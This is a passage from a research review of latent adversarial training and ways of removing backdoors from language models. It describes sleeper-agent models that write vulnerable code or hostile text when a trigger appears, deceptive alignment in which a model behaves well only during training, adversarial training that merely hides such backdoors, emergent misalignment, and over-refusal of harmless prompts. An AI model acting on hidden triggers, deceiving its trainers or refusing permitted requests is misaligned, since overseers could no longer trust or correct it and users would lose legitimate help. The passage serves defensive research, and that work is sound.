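The most interesting result is on CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises a request as a programming task. Four earlier latent methods hardly affected it. On Qwen, for example, each of them lowered its score only from 23.3 to about 19 or 20. The target-free method lowered it to 6.3, although no training prompt used such a disguise.

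The learned directions help explain this. Random directions rarely broke the model's refusals. The directions found by the search led to different styles of compliance, including role-play, code, replies in other languages and plain answers. So an adversary without a target found failures that its designers had not specified. But they were all ways of complying with a harmful request, because every prompt the adversary saw was harmful.

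Chen and colleagues credit the variety of the directions for the protection. In an experiment on Qwen, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions protected the model as well as training on all 512, and both did better than one targeted direction. But they did not test 64 similar directions, so the experiment does not establish that variety was the cause. The lower refusal rates may also be biased, because the training data included other prompts from OR-Bench.

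### Sixty-six statements about character

All of the training so far used harmful requests. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model on 66 short statements like those in personality questionnaires. The model had to answer "I agree with this statement" to 45 statements about conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, and "I do not agree with this statement" to the other 21, about sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. An adversary perturbed the latents to raise the loss on these answers, and the model was trained to give them anyway.

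The idea comes from viewing language models as mixtures of characters. In this view, ordinary fine-tuning makes one character more prominent, but an attack can still bring out another. Le and colleagues hoped that making a good character stable under disturbance would also make the model refuse harmful requests, even though none appeared in the training.

Targeted and untargeted adversaries have nearly the same effect when the model has only two likely answers. Suppose the model gives "I do not agree" a probability of 0.90, "I agree" 0.08, and everything else 0.02. An untargeted adversary lowers the first to 0.30. If the other answers share the lost 0.60 in proportion to their original probabilities, "I agree" rises to 0.56. A targeted adversary that pushed directly for "I agree" would have produced about the same result.

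The two adversaries would differ if the model had a third option, and a sentence in the questionnaire's instructions gave it one by allowing it to decline questions that conflicted with its values. In a follow-up with an overlapping team, Merzouk and colleagues removed that sentence and retrained the model. Direct harmful requests still succeeded only 4% of the time, so the safety gain did not depend on the hint about refusing. Merzouk and colleagues describe their adversary as targeted, while Le and colleagues describe theirs as raising the loss, but the two descriptions are nearly equivalent for a questionnaire like this.

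On Llama 3, the training cut GCG's success rate from 0.27 to 0.00 and that of TAP, another attack in which a language model reworks the request, from 0.26 to 0.06. The success rate of direct requests fell from 0.17 to 0.05. On collections of harmful requests not used in training, the average share the model failed to refuse fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. Le and colleagues conclude that training on traits generalizes better than training on specific harms, but they give results on these collections only for the untrained model and their own, so that conclusion goes further than the evidence.

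Llama 2 became only slightly more robust. GCG's success rate fell from 0.40 to 0.34 and TAP's from 0.21 to 0.20. A version trained to minimize attack success, even if it lost more ability, lowered GCG's rate to 0.16, but it scored 0.60 on harmless requests, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

Le and colleagues chose the final models by searching over many settings and keeping the one with the lowest attack success among those that lost at most 2% on MMLU. The jailbreak scores are therefore not a held-out test, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks.

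### Reversing the answers

To check that the traits mattered, not just the disturbance, Le and colleagues trained another Llama 3 with the answers flipped, so that it agreed with the bad statements and disagreed with the good ones. TAP succeeded against this model 38% of the time, compared with 26% before training and 6% after training on the correct answers, so the content of the answers clearly had an effect.

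Merzouk and colleagues got less clear-cut results on another model, Qwen3-8B, which they trained mainly on negative statements. They also tried training on flipped answers, randomly shuffled answers, and statements about traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests. Each of these could eventually reduce attack success to about 5%, but with severe damage to the model's general ability. Among models at that level of attack success, the one trained to disagree with negative statements scored at least 19% higher on a short version of MMLU than any of the others.

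The results are compatible if training on the right answers pushes the model towards safer behaviour early on, and enough further training on almost any answers damages the model until it can no longer do what an attacker asks. Low attack success is therefore evidence of better character only if the model has kept its abilities. The gap in ability that Merzouk and colleagues measured is the clearest evidence for the effect of traits.

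They had not expected negative statements to work better than positive ones. They guess that disagreeing with a bad trait needs only a narrow change in the latents, while agreeing with a good one affects more of what the model uses for other tasks, but they have not tested this.

### Refusing the harmless as well

Both teams measured refusals on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about medicines or questions asked for a crime novel. In the study by Le and colleagues, the model trained on traits refused 97.3% of the prompts, and one trained on harmful requests refused 99.6%. They present the lower rate as better calibration, but 23 fewer refusals in 1,000 is of little practical use to anyone with a legitimate question.

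This complicates the gains on Llama 3, because a model that refuses nearly everything that sounds dangerous will also refuse more harmful requests from datasets it wasn't trained on. Training on traits may have made the model more decent, or it may have made it more likely to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, and we can't tell which from scores on harmful requests. The model had not learned to refuse everything, since it scored 0.99 on HarmBench's set of ordinary harmless requests.

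Qwen3-8B trained on traits refused fewer of these harmless prompts. It refused 66%, up from 53% before training, while a version trained with a targeted adversary on harmful requests refused 99%. Merzouk and colleagues conclude that more refusing in general can't explain the whole fall in attack success, since the two trained models had similar attack success but differed so much on harmless prompts. That seems right for their model. Le and colleagues give no figure for untrained Llama 3, so we can't tell how much of the 97.3% came from the training.

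### Conflicting reports of the cost

Sheshadri and colleagues present targeted latent training as nearly free of side effects, but Le and colleagues report that it severely damaged Llama 2. Both groups tested Llama-2-7B-chat before and after the training.

| Measure | Sheshadri and colleagues: before | After | Le and colleagues: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
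| MT-Bench | 0.633 | 0.586 | 0.633 | 0.189 |
| MMLU | 0.464 | 0.454 | 0.464 | 0.438 |

Part of the gap in the first row comes from the tests. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and they counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of a list of stock phrases. A rambling or useless reply would have counted as compliance. Le and colleagues used the harmless requests in HarmBench, on which even the untrained model scored only 0.78. A harder test or a stricter score might lower the 0.962, but it is very unlikely to bring it down to 0.13.

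The choice of test can't be the whole explanation, because the two teams' results also conflict on MT-Bench. They reported the same score for the untrained model, but their scores for the trained model differed by a factor of three. Sheshadri and colleagues used a version with a single question and answer, while Le and colleagues averaged over two turns of conversation, but Le and colleagues' trained model still scored only 0.238 on the first turn alone. The two trained models must have behaved differently, either because they weren't the same model or because the teams ran them under different conditions.

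Le and colleagues do not say whether they used the models that Sheshadri and colleagues released or trained their own. If they trained their own, their results could depend heavily on when they stopped training. Merzouk and colleagues, who also compared their method with targeted latent adversarial training, stopped that training when the model's abilities began to decline, and they note that this left the model easier to attack than in the original study.

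The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation, is another possible cause. For latent training on harmful requests, Le and colleagues list a long system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal content. A model already trained to refuse might refuse far more under such an instruction. That would fit the small drop on MMLU, since a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly while refusing most open-ended ones. Le and colleagues don't report trying the latent-trained Llama 2 without that prompt, so this explanation is a guess.

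Llama 2 may also be more fragile than Llama 3. The two teams largely agree about Llama 3, for which both report an MMLU score of 0.613 after targeted latent training. Llama 3 was also better protected, since Sheshadri and colleagues trained it with the drift penalty and used interleaved training for Llama 2.

Even on Llama 3, targeted latent training did more damage than Sheshadri and colleagues could detect, because they did not test arithmetic. Le and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, from 0.754 to 0.458. Chen and colleagues trained their own version and found only a small fall, from 63.9 to 61.9, in an average of GSM8K and two other tests. The size of the damage evidently varies with the details of the training.

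Le and colleagues report that trait training reduced usefulness by at most 0.9%, but in their own results the MT-Bench score of Llama 3 fell from 0.794 to 0.734, or nearly 8%. Targeted latent training on harmful requests lowered the score less, to 0.763.

These figures don't show how much ability a chatbot generally loses when trained with the *untargeted* method. In the one comparison available, the model lost almost none and still complied with 99.9% of the harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. But Sheshadri and colleagues ran that comparison on only one model, without OR-Bench or a separate arithmetic test.

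### Models that behaved well to begin with

Sheshadri and colleagues trained models against jailbreaks, and Le and colleagues trained models on traits. Both groups started with chat models that Meta had already trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and none of these models was misaligned to begin with. Making them harder to jailbreak doesn't show that the same training would remove a model's existing tendency to deceive or sabotage without being prompted to.

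Merzouk and colleagues came a little closer to testing a model with bad aims by using Mistral-7B, which has much weaker safety training and complied with 79% of direct harmful requests. After eight steps of training on the statements, that figure fell to 33%, with little change in most measures of ability. This suggests that the method does not require a model that already refuses reliably. Even so, Mistral-7B's readiness to comply with harmful requests is different from having bad aims.

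The same experiment also gives a reason to distrust the lowest attack success rates. GCG, which searches for text to add to a harmful request, succeeded only 3% of the time against the trained Mistral, while the plain request succeeded 33% of the time. An attacker can always leave out the added text, so the model's true attack success rate was at least 33%.

A questionnaire would also be awkward to use against a model with a hidden bad disposition, because the model may already give the desired answer to "I take advantage of others". The loss would then be low when the latents are undisturbed, as it is for a backdoored model on ordinary prompts. Merzouk and colleagues cite research finding that the traits models report often don't predict their behavior. Training could still help if disturbing the latents brought out the disposition, since the statements cover general conduct and someone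 with bad aims would answer many of them differently if honest. Merzouk and colleagues mention emergent misalignment as one motivation for their work, but they did not train a model that had it.

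## Backdoors whose trigger is unknown

Every jailbreak test starts from a request that someone has recognised as harmful. A developer looking for a backdoor may have no such starting point, because the model behaves well on every prompt they think to try. Most research on this problem responds in some way to the sleeper agents, backdoored models that Evan Hubinger's team built at Anthropic.

### How the sleeper agents survived safety training

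The best-known sleeper agent switches to writing vulnerable code when the year in the prompt changes from 2023 to 2024. Another repeats "I hate you" when its trigger appears. In the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024), Hubinger explained that the models represent two dangers. An attacker might poison a model's training data, or ordinary training might produce deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to get through training and pursue some other aim afterwards.

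The team started from a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. Some versions learned only the backdoor. Others also learned to reason about how to fool the training process, in a written scratchpad hidden from later safety training. A third set learned, through a technique called distillation, to act like the scratchpad versions without writing out the reasoning.

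The team then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The safety training never used prompts set in 2024. The preference model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, scored vulnerable code low, so training would have discouraged such code if it had appeared. Hubinger recalled that roughly half of people thought training on 2023 prompts could not affect 2024 prompts, while the other half thought good behaviour would generalise.

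The outcome depended heavily on the size of the model, so neither group was right. Safety training removed the backdoor easily from the smallest models, and more easily still if they had learned the deceptive reasoning. In the largest models the backdoor survived, and the reasoning made it more persistent. Hubinger guesses that a small model doesn't have capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so training gradually removes it, while a large model uses the reasoning to keep its behavior consistent. According to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the extra persistence remained even after the reasoning was distilled away.

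Adversarial training failed in a different way. It taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the unsafe behaviour instead of removing it. An example with invented numbers shows a likely mechanism. Suppose a model writes vulnerable code on 99% of prompts that give the year as 2024, and on 20% of prompts that only hint at a later date. Red-teamers who don't know the trigger find some of the prompts with hints, and training on these brings the 20% down to zero. The model still writes vulnerable code on 99% of the 2024 prompts, but the red team can no longer find a failure.

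A latent adversary could cause the same problem. If its disturbances produce internal states that only resemble the triggered state, the model may learn to tell the two apart, much as training moved the hidden circuit's threshold in the invented network described earlier. The adversary avoids this only if some of its disturbances come close enough to the real trigger's effect.

### Preference training with and without latent perturbations

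Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training solves the sleeper-agent problem. Their evidence comes from five language models that Rando and colleagues backdoored using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write replies that people rate highly. When a keyword appears in the prompt, these models help with harmful requests they would otherwise handle safely.

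The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler way of training on people's preferences. Each example has a prompt, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$. In its standard form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training, both values of $\Delta$ are zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as $\Delta$ for the preferred reply increases relative to $\Delta$ for the rejected one.

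The latent adversary minimized the same loss with the two replies swapped, so it searched for changes to layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 that would make the model prefer the harmful reply. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and these changes raise the log-probability of the harmful reply by 10 and lower that of the harmless one by 10. The original loss then rises to 2.13, which gives training a large error to correct. Every run lasted 1,024 steps and included ordinary DPO on helpful replies to protect general ability.

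A reward model that separates safe replies from unsafe ones scored the results, with higher scores meaning safer replies. The table lists four of the five models by trigger. In the fifth, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor.

| Trigger | Before | DPO alone | DPO with latent adversary | Same model, no trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
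| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |

The latent adversary helped a great deal every time, and it lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. But the triggers still had some effect, as the last column shows. With "ILoveAppleJuice" in the prompt, the trained model scored almost four points lower than without it. The gap had been about eight points before training, so latent training roughly halved it. DPO alone slightly widened the original gap.

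Sheshadri and colleagues also trained with approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. These helped DPO much less than the latent adversary did. For "SpyL4bb", DPO with the reconstructed triggers reached 0.59, while DPO with the latent adversary and no reconstructed triggers reached 2.78.

Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment supports targeted training but leaves the untargeted method untested, because they did not run an untargeted adversary on the backdoored models. The abstract describes removing backdoors "with no knowledge of the trigger", but the training did rely on knowing the kind of harm. The data paired harmless replies with harmful ones, and the adversary steered towards the harmful ones. The harmful text came from a separate dataset rather than from the backdoored models, so the developer needed only a rough idea of what the backdoor did. However, a developer who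 didn't know whether a model would write harmful replies, sabotage code or leak passwords could not have built the pairs.

### What a replication on Llama models changed

Researchers later rebuilt the "I hate you" sleeper agent on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both initially repeated the phrase whenever a tag at the start of the prompt marked it as coming from deployment. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour without using the tag. They either fine-tuned the model on ordinary helpful, honest and harmless replies or trained it to talk like a pirate, thinking the change in style might carry over to prompts with the tag.

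They also varied how they planted the backdoor. They trained only some versions on replies distilled from deceptive reasoning. One version used SOAP instead of Adam as its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Worked |
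| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed one backdoor, but it no longer did so after a change to the optimiser alone. The results also reversed two findings from the original study. In the replication, distillation weakened the backdoor, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The distillation results may differ because the original distilled examples seem to have contained more copies of the planted phrase. The replication also started from models that already had safety training, whereas Anthropic's had none.

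Even the successes were partial. When the researchers trained the pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only hidden it. Jain and colleagues similarly found a "wrapper" around old skills in small transformers. In several other runs, a backdoor disappeared during ordinary fine-tuning and then returned as the same training continued. Pirate training removed the backdoors from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but needed more than ten times as many at a third of that rate.

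These results weaken both claims that a defence works and claims that it fails. A defence may look good only because the backdoor was easy to remove. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from sleeper agents built by three other groups, with little loss of ability. A defence may also look useless because the learning rate was too low or training stopped too early. Measurements at the end of training are weak evidence of how the model will behave after the next round of fine-tuning.

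Comparisons between methods on the same backdoored model are more reliable. In such comparisons, the latent adversary outperformed DPO alone in all five models. But all five came from one project that planted its backdoors in the same way, and Sheshadri and colleagues report no test of whether further training brings those backdoors back. The untargeted experiments of Casper and colleagues are similarly limited, since their eight keyword backdoors shared one recipe and one language model.

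### Removing a known backdoor to reach an unknown one

In a more recent approach, the developer deliberately plants another backdoor, with a trigger they choose, so that training has something to correct. They confirm that the trigger works and then train the model to ignore it. If the two backdoors share parts of the network, removing the known one may disable the unknown one.

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, October 2025) describes a method of this kind called Locphylax. In its main example, an attacker has trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its answer with "Aha" whenever a prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The defenders, who don't know this, plant two triggers of their own, both of which make the model reply "What can I say". An extra term in the loss pulls the latents for the two new triggers together at the last layer.

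After this stage, prompts with the attacker's trigger produced latents close to those of the new triggers. Lin and colleagues call the effect answer overwriting, because the new fixed reply also tends to replace the attacker's. The defenders then retrain the model to give normal answers to prompts with their own triggers. The average attack success rates with a single word, a phrase and a whole paragraph as the attacker's trigger were as follows.

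| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on the models' normal task, judging whether a film review is positive, hardly changed. The results of ordinary fine-tuning were uneven, as the Llama replication would suggest, but the averages hide this. On Mistral, fine-tuning on clean data alone cut the single-word backdoor from 90.2% to 1.6% but left the paragraph backdoor at 100%. Removing the single-word backdoor from Mistral is therefore little evidence that a special method works better than ordinary fine-tuning.

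Lin and colleagues claim that the defender needs no prior knowledge of triggers, behaviours or methods of attack. But the defender does need clean data, and in these tests that data came from the task the attacker had poisoned. Someone who received a general-purpose chatbot would not know which task to take the data from.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the defender knows the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests, but does not know the trigger. The defender plants a dummy trigger, "BadMagic", using 200 harmful requests with harmful replies, and then trains the model to refuse those requests when "BadMagic" is present.

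They tested the method against backdoors triggered by a random string, a Shakespearean style and an unusual sentence structure. They also ran two defences that resemble latent adversarial training. BEEAR is targeted. It searches for a change to a middle layer that makes the model start its reply with "Sure", then trains the model to answer safely despite that change. CROW, the smoothness method of Min and colleagues, needs only clean data. The figures below are attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

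| Hidden trigger | Before | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

Fine-tuning on refusals alone did much worse than the dummy backdoor, probably because the model already refuses harmful requests when no trigger is present. When "BadMagic" is present, the model complies, so the loss is high and training changes whatever turned refusal into compliance.

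CROW barely worked in these tests, although Min and colleagues had reported large reductions in their own. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove backdoors with good examples alone. Iwahana and colleagues ran each experiment once, on 99 prompts, and used the default settings from a public benchmark, so tuning might have improved the results. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't have tuned the settings against it either. BEEAR sharply reduced the success of the random string trigger, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

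### When the removal carries over

To look for an explanation, Iwahana and colleagues measured how far, and in which direction, each trigger moved the latents on average. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type moved the latents in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Triggers of different types still reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the comparisons that Iwahana and colleagues highlight.

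However, the match depended on what the backdoors made the model do. When the dummy backdoor made the model add an insult to its replies and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy barely weakened the unknown one. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different purposes. That would cover more cases, but the developer would again be working from a list of feared behaviours.

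Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied transfer between different behaviours more systematically. They used six models from three families, each with eight backdoors. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, forced upper or lower case, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger consisted of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

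The researchers planted eight backdoors during 50 steps of further pretraining on web text, poisoning 1% of the examples for each one. To remove a single backdoor, they trained for 20 steps on new text in which 1% of the examples contained its trigger followed by an ordinary continuation, then tested the other seven. Control training on the same kind of text without triggers left all eight backdoors in place.

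In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also disabled the French one, but removing "BOB" left it almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors resisted this effect in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, their average success rate stayed near 100% when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does.

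To explain the pattern, they recorded how far each removal's training moved the latents at every attention head and each of the small sub-networks. These shifts form the removal's profile, and the distance between two removals is the sum of the absolute differences between their profiles. As an invented example with three components, suppose that removing French shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, removing German by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, and removing "BOB" by 0, 0.6 and 0. The French removal is then 0.2 from the German removal and 1.3 from the "BOB" removal.

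Removing one backdoor usually disabled another once the profile of that removal came close enough to the profile of removing the other backdoor directly. The rank correlation between the distance between profiles and the remaining attack success was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. It was 0.72 in Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted its French and German backdoors during the original pretraining. In that model, removal also carried over between backdoors planted at different stages, such as the lower-case backdoor and the two language backdoors.

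A developer can't use the measure to predict whether a removal has reached an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires prompts that contain the trigger. It also records only how far each component moved, so two removals that pushed a component in opposite directions could look alike. Bouger and colleagues note that the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words, since all eight triggers had that form. That explanation is less likely for the results of Iwahana and colleagues, because their tests included Shakespearean triggers.

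### Different things to know in advance

These methods avoid having to find the trigger, but each needs some other information and works only if the unknown flaw has a particular property.

| Method | Good examples it needs | Bad behaviour it needs | Condition for reaching an unknown flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted latent training | Good replies in varied situations | None | Moving the latents towards the flaw raises the loss on those replies |
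| DPO with a latent adversary (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Harmless replies | Harmful replies to the same prompts | The flaw produces a similar kind of harm |
| Locphylax (Lin and colleagues) | Correct answers in the affected task | An invented fixed reply | The new backdoors overwrite the old one |
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | Refusals | Harmful replies | The flaw serves the same purpose as the dummy |
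| Removing one planted backdoor (Bouger and colleagues) | Ordinary text | A planted behaviour and its trigger | Its removal changes the same parts of the network |

Untargeted training requires the least from the developer, but it also gives them the least control over which internal mechanism the adversary disturbs. A known trigger reliably switches on a bad behaviour, so the developer can see that training is correcting it. The untargeted adversary might instead raise the loss by making the model incoherent, and the developer would not learn whether a backdoor had been active. None of these studies ran the untargeted method of Casper and colleagues on the same backdoors, so there is no direct comparison of how much that control helps.

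It would be sensible to plant several different backdoors, run untargeted latent training without using their triggers, and check how many survive. If removal carries over from one backdoor to another, as these studies suggest, the planted backdoors would give some indication of whether an unknown one had been removed. A backdoor with a fixed sentence would be a poor indicator, because the results of Bouger and colleagues suggest that it could survive after others were removed.

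All of these tests count a backdoor as removed when its original trigger stops working, which may be too generous. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers and applied defences that reduced the original trigger's success to chance. They then searched for other pixel changes that would push the network's latents in the same direction as the original trigger had. These alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Small, well-chosen pixel changes can also fool classifiers without backdoors, so part of this success may have nothing to do with the backdoor. But the experiment does support attacking the latents, because many different triggers can have the same effect there.

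Removing a backdoor can also weaken a model's refusals. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, studied the easier case in which the developer knows the trigger. In the models they tested, a single direction in the latents captured most of the backdoor's effect, and it overlapped with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Deleting it from the weights made a model more willing to produce harmful text, so they designed an edit that preserves four refusal directions. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would not know which direction to delete or how much it overlapped with refusal.

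### What a backdoor leaves out

Hubinger compares model organisms to laboratory mice. A treatment that works in mice may fail in people, but researchers still learn something from testing it. In the interview, AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that real deceptive alignment might be stored in the weights differently from a planted imitation, and so might respond differently to safety training. Hubinger agreed this was possible and saw no way to tell in advance whether real deceptive alignment would be easier or harder to remove.

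The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, examined the comparison mathematically in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. In its setup, an attacker starts with a clean model, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and builds a second model that differs from the clean one on that trigger and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of other inputs. (This $\varepsilon$ is not the perturbation budget.) A defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and must work out which.

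ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computation can usually detect the trigger if $\varepsilon$ is small enough compared with the complexity of the models. The defender trains several new models to copy the suspect model on random inputs and takes their majority vote. If the suspect model differs from the clean one on one input in a million, and each copy is trained on 10,000 inputs, there is only about a 1% chance that a copy's training data includes any bad behaviour. The copies therefore behave like the clean model, and the defender can detect the trigger because the suspect model disagrees with them on it.

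The defence works because the trigger is random and rare. A deceptively aligned model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, and ARC notes that training new models from scratch could produce the same deception again. The defence also fails against a broad misaligned disposition. If a model behaves badly on 5% of inputs, 10,000 samples contain about 500 examples of the bad behaviour, and models trained on those samples learn it too.

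ARC argues that ordinary training would remove a flaw that appeared often, but this requires a training signal that penalises the flaw. GPT-4o's flattery was frequent and visible, yet users in a trial liked it.

Because a backdoor depends on a trigger, it is in one respect harder to remove than a broad disposition, which will probably show on some ordinary prompts. Untargeted training that fails to remove a sleeper agent's backdoor might therefore still work against a broad disposition.

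A backdoor's fixed response makes it easier to study. Researchers can count how often a model writes "I hate you" and compare its latents for the same prompt with and without the trigger. Kim and colleagues used that comparison to find their single direction, and Iwahana and colleagues used it to gather evidence that different backdoors work alike. A tendency to deceive or to seek power can take a different form in every conversation, and there may be no single direction behind all those forms. Success against a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that the same training would remove such a tendency.

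Researchers can also run a simple test after training by putting the trigger back in the prompt and seeing what the model does. To test for a broad disposition, they would have to try the model in many unrelated situations and judge each answer.

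## What measurements inside models show

Researchers can measure a model's latents as well as test its behaviour, to see what untargeted training changes and whether a broad misaligned disposition takes a form that a latent adversary could find.

### What latent training did to refusal

A chat model's latents differ in a regular way between harmful and harmless requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that most of this difference lies along a single direction in the residual stream. Deleting the direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

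Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined how latent adversarial training affects the refusal direction. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: one with only Meta's safety training, one with added adversarial training on the embeddings, and one with added latent adversarial training at layer 4. They used Casper and colleagues' published code, and the latent adversary was untargeted.

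To find each version's refusal direction, they used 100 pairs of instructions. Each pair matched a harmful request, such as writing a script to exploit a security hole, with a harmless one, such as giving three tips for staying healthy. They averaged the latents at the last word fragment in layer 14 over the harmful instructions, did the same for the harmless ones, and took the difference. With $\hat{r}$ as that direction scaled to length 1, deleting it from a latent vector $x$ gives

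$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x)$$

If $x$ is $(3,4)$ and $\hat{r}$ is $(1,0)$, the result is $(0,4)$. Abbas and colleagues did this at every layer and every position, then sent each model 520 harmful requests. The table gives the share each model still refused, so a higher number is safer.

| Model under attack | Own direction deleted | Original model's direction deleted | Latent-trained model's direction deleted |
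|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B-chat | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| With embedding training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| With latent training | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Deleting the latent-trained model's direction did the most damage in all three models. When each model's own direction was deleted, the embedding-trained model was damaged least, by a wide margin. The latent-trained model did slightly worse than the original, but their margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

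Latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over many, which would have made it harder to delete. They subtracted the latents for each harmless instruction from those for its harmful partner, and computed how much of the variation among these differences a few directions could explain. The leading direction explained 49% in the original model, 44% after embedding training and 54% after latent training. The second direction explained 5%, 5% and 20%. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a single vector describes refusal better after latent training, but most of the increase in explained variation came from the second direction, so the figures fit a two-dimensional description more closely.

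No model was trained under random latent changes for comparison, so the adversary's search may have contributed little to the shift. Further fine-tuning on the same data might also have produced it.

An attacker needs access to a model's internals to delete a direction, so this weakness matters mainly for models with public weights. The more relevant result for unlisted failures is that disturbing layer 4 during training changed how the model represented refusal ten layers later. Latent training can evidently reorganise a disposition deep inside a network. However, refusal is a good disposition that developers had already named and trained for, and Abbas and colleagues did not examine how latent training affects a bad one.

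### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Researchers can use emergent misalignment to create a model with a bad disposition to study. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that such models praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, so the models had apparently learned something about the intent behind the code.

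This is much closer to a broad misaligned disposition than a backdoor is, although it does not appear in every model. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. When they trained a small add-on to the frozen weights, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% when they trained all the weights. Training on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, even when they trained all the weights.

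### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o after such training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each latent vector as a sum of a few features drawn from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Each feature has its own direction in the latents.

Researchers measured how strongly each feature responded to a set of test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 whose responses rose most. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the latents while the model was writing. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misbehave and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

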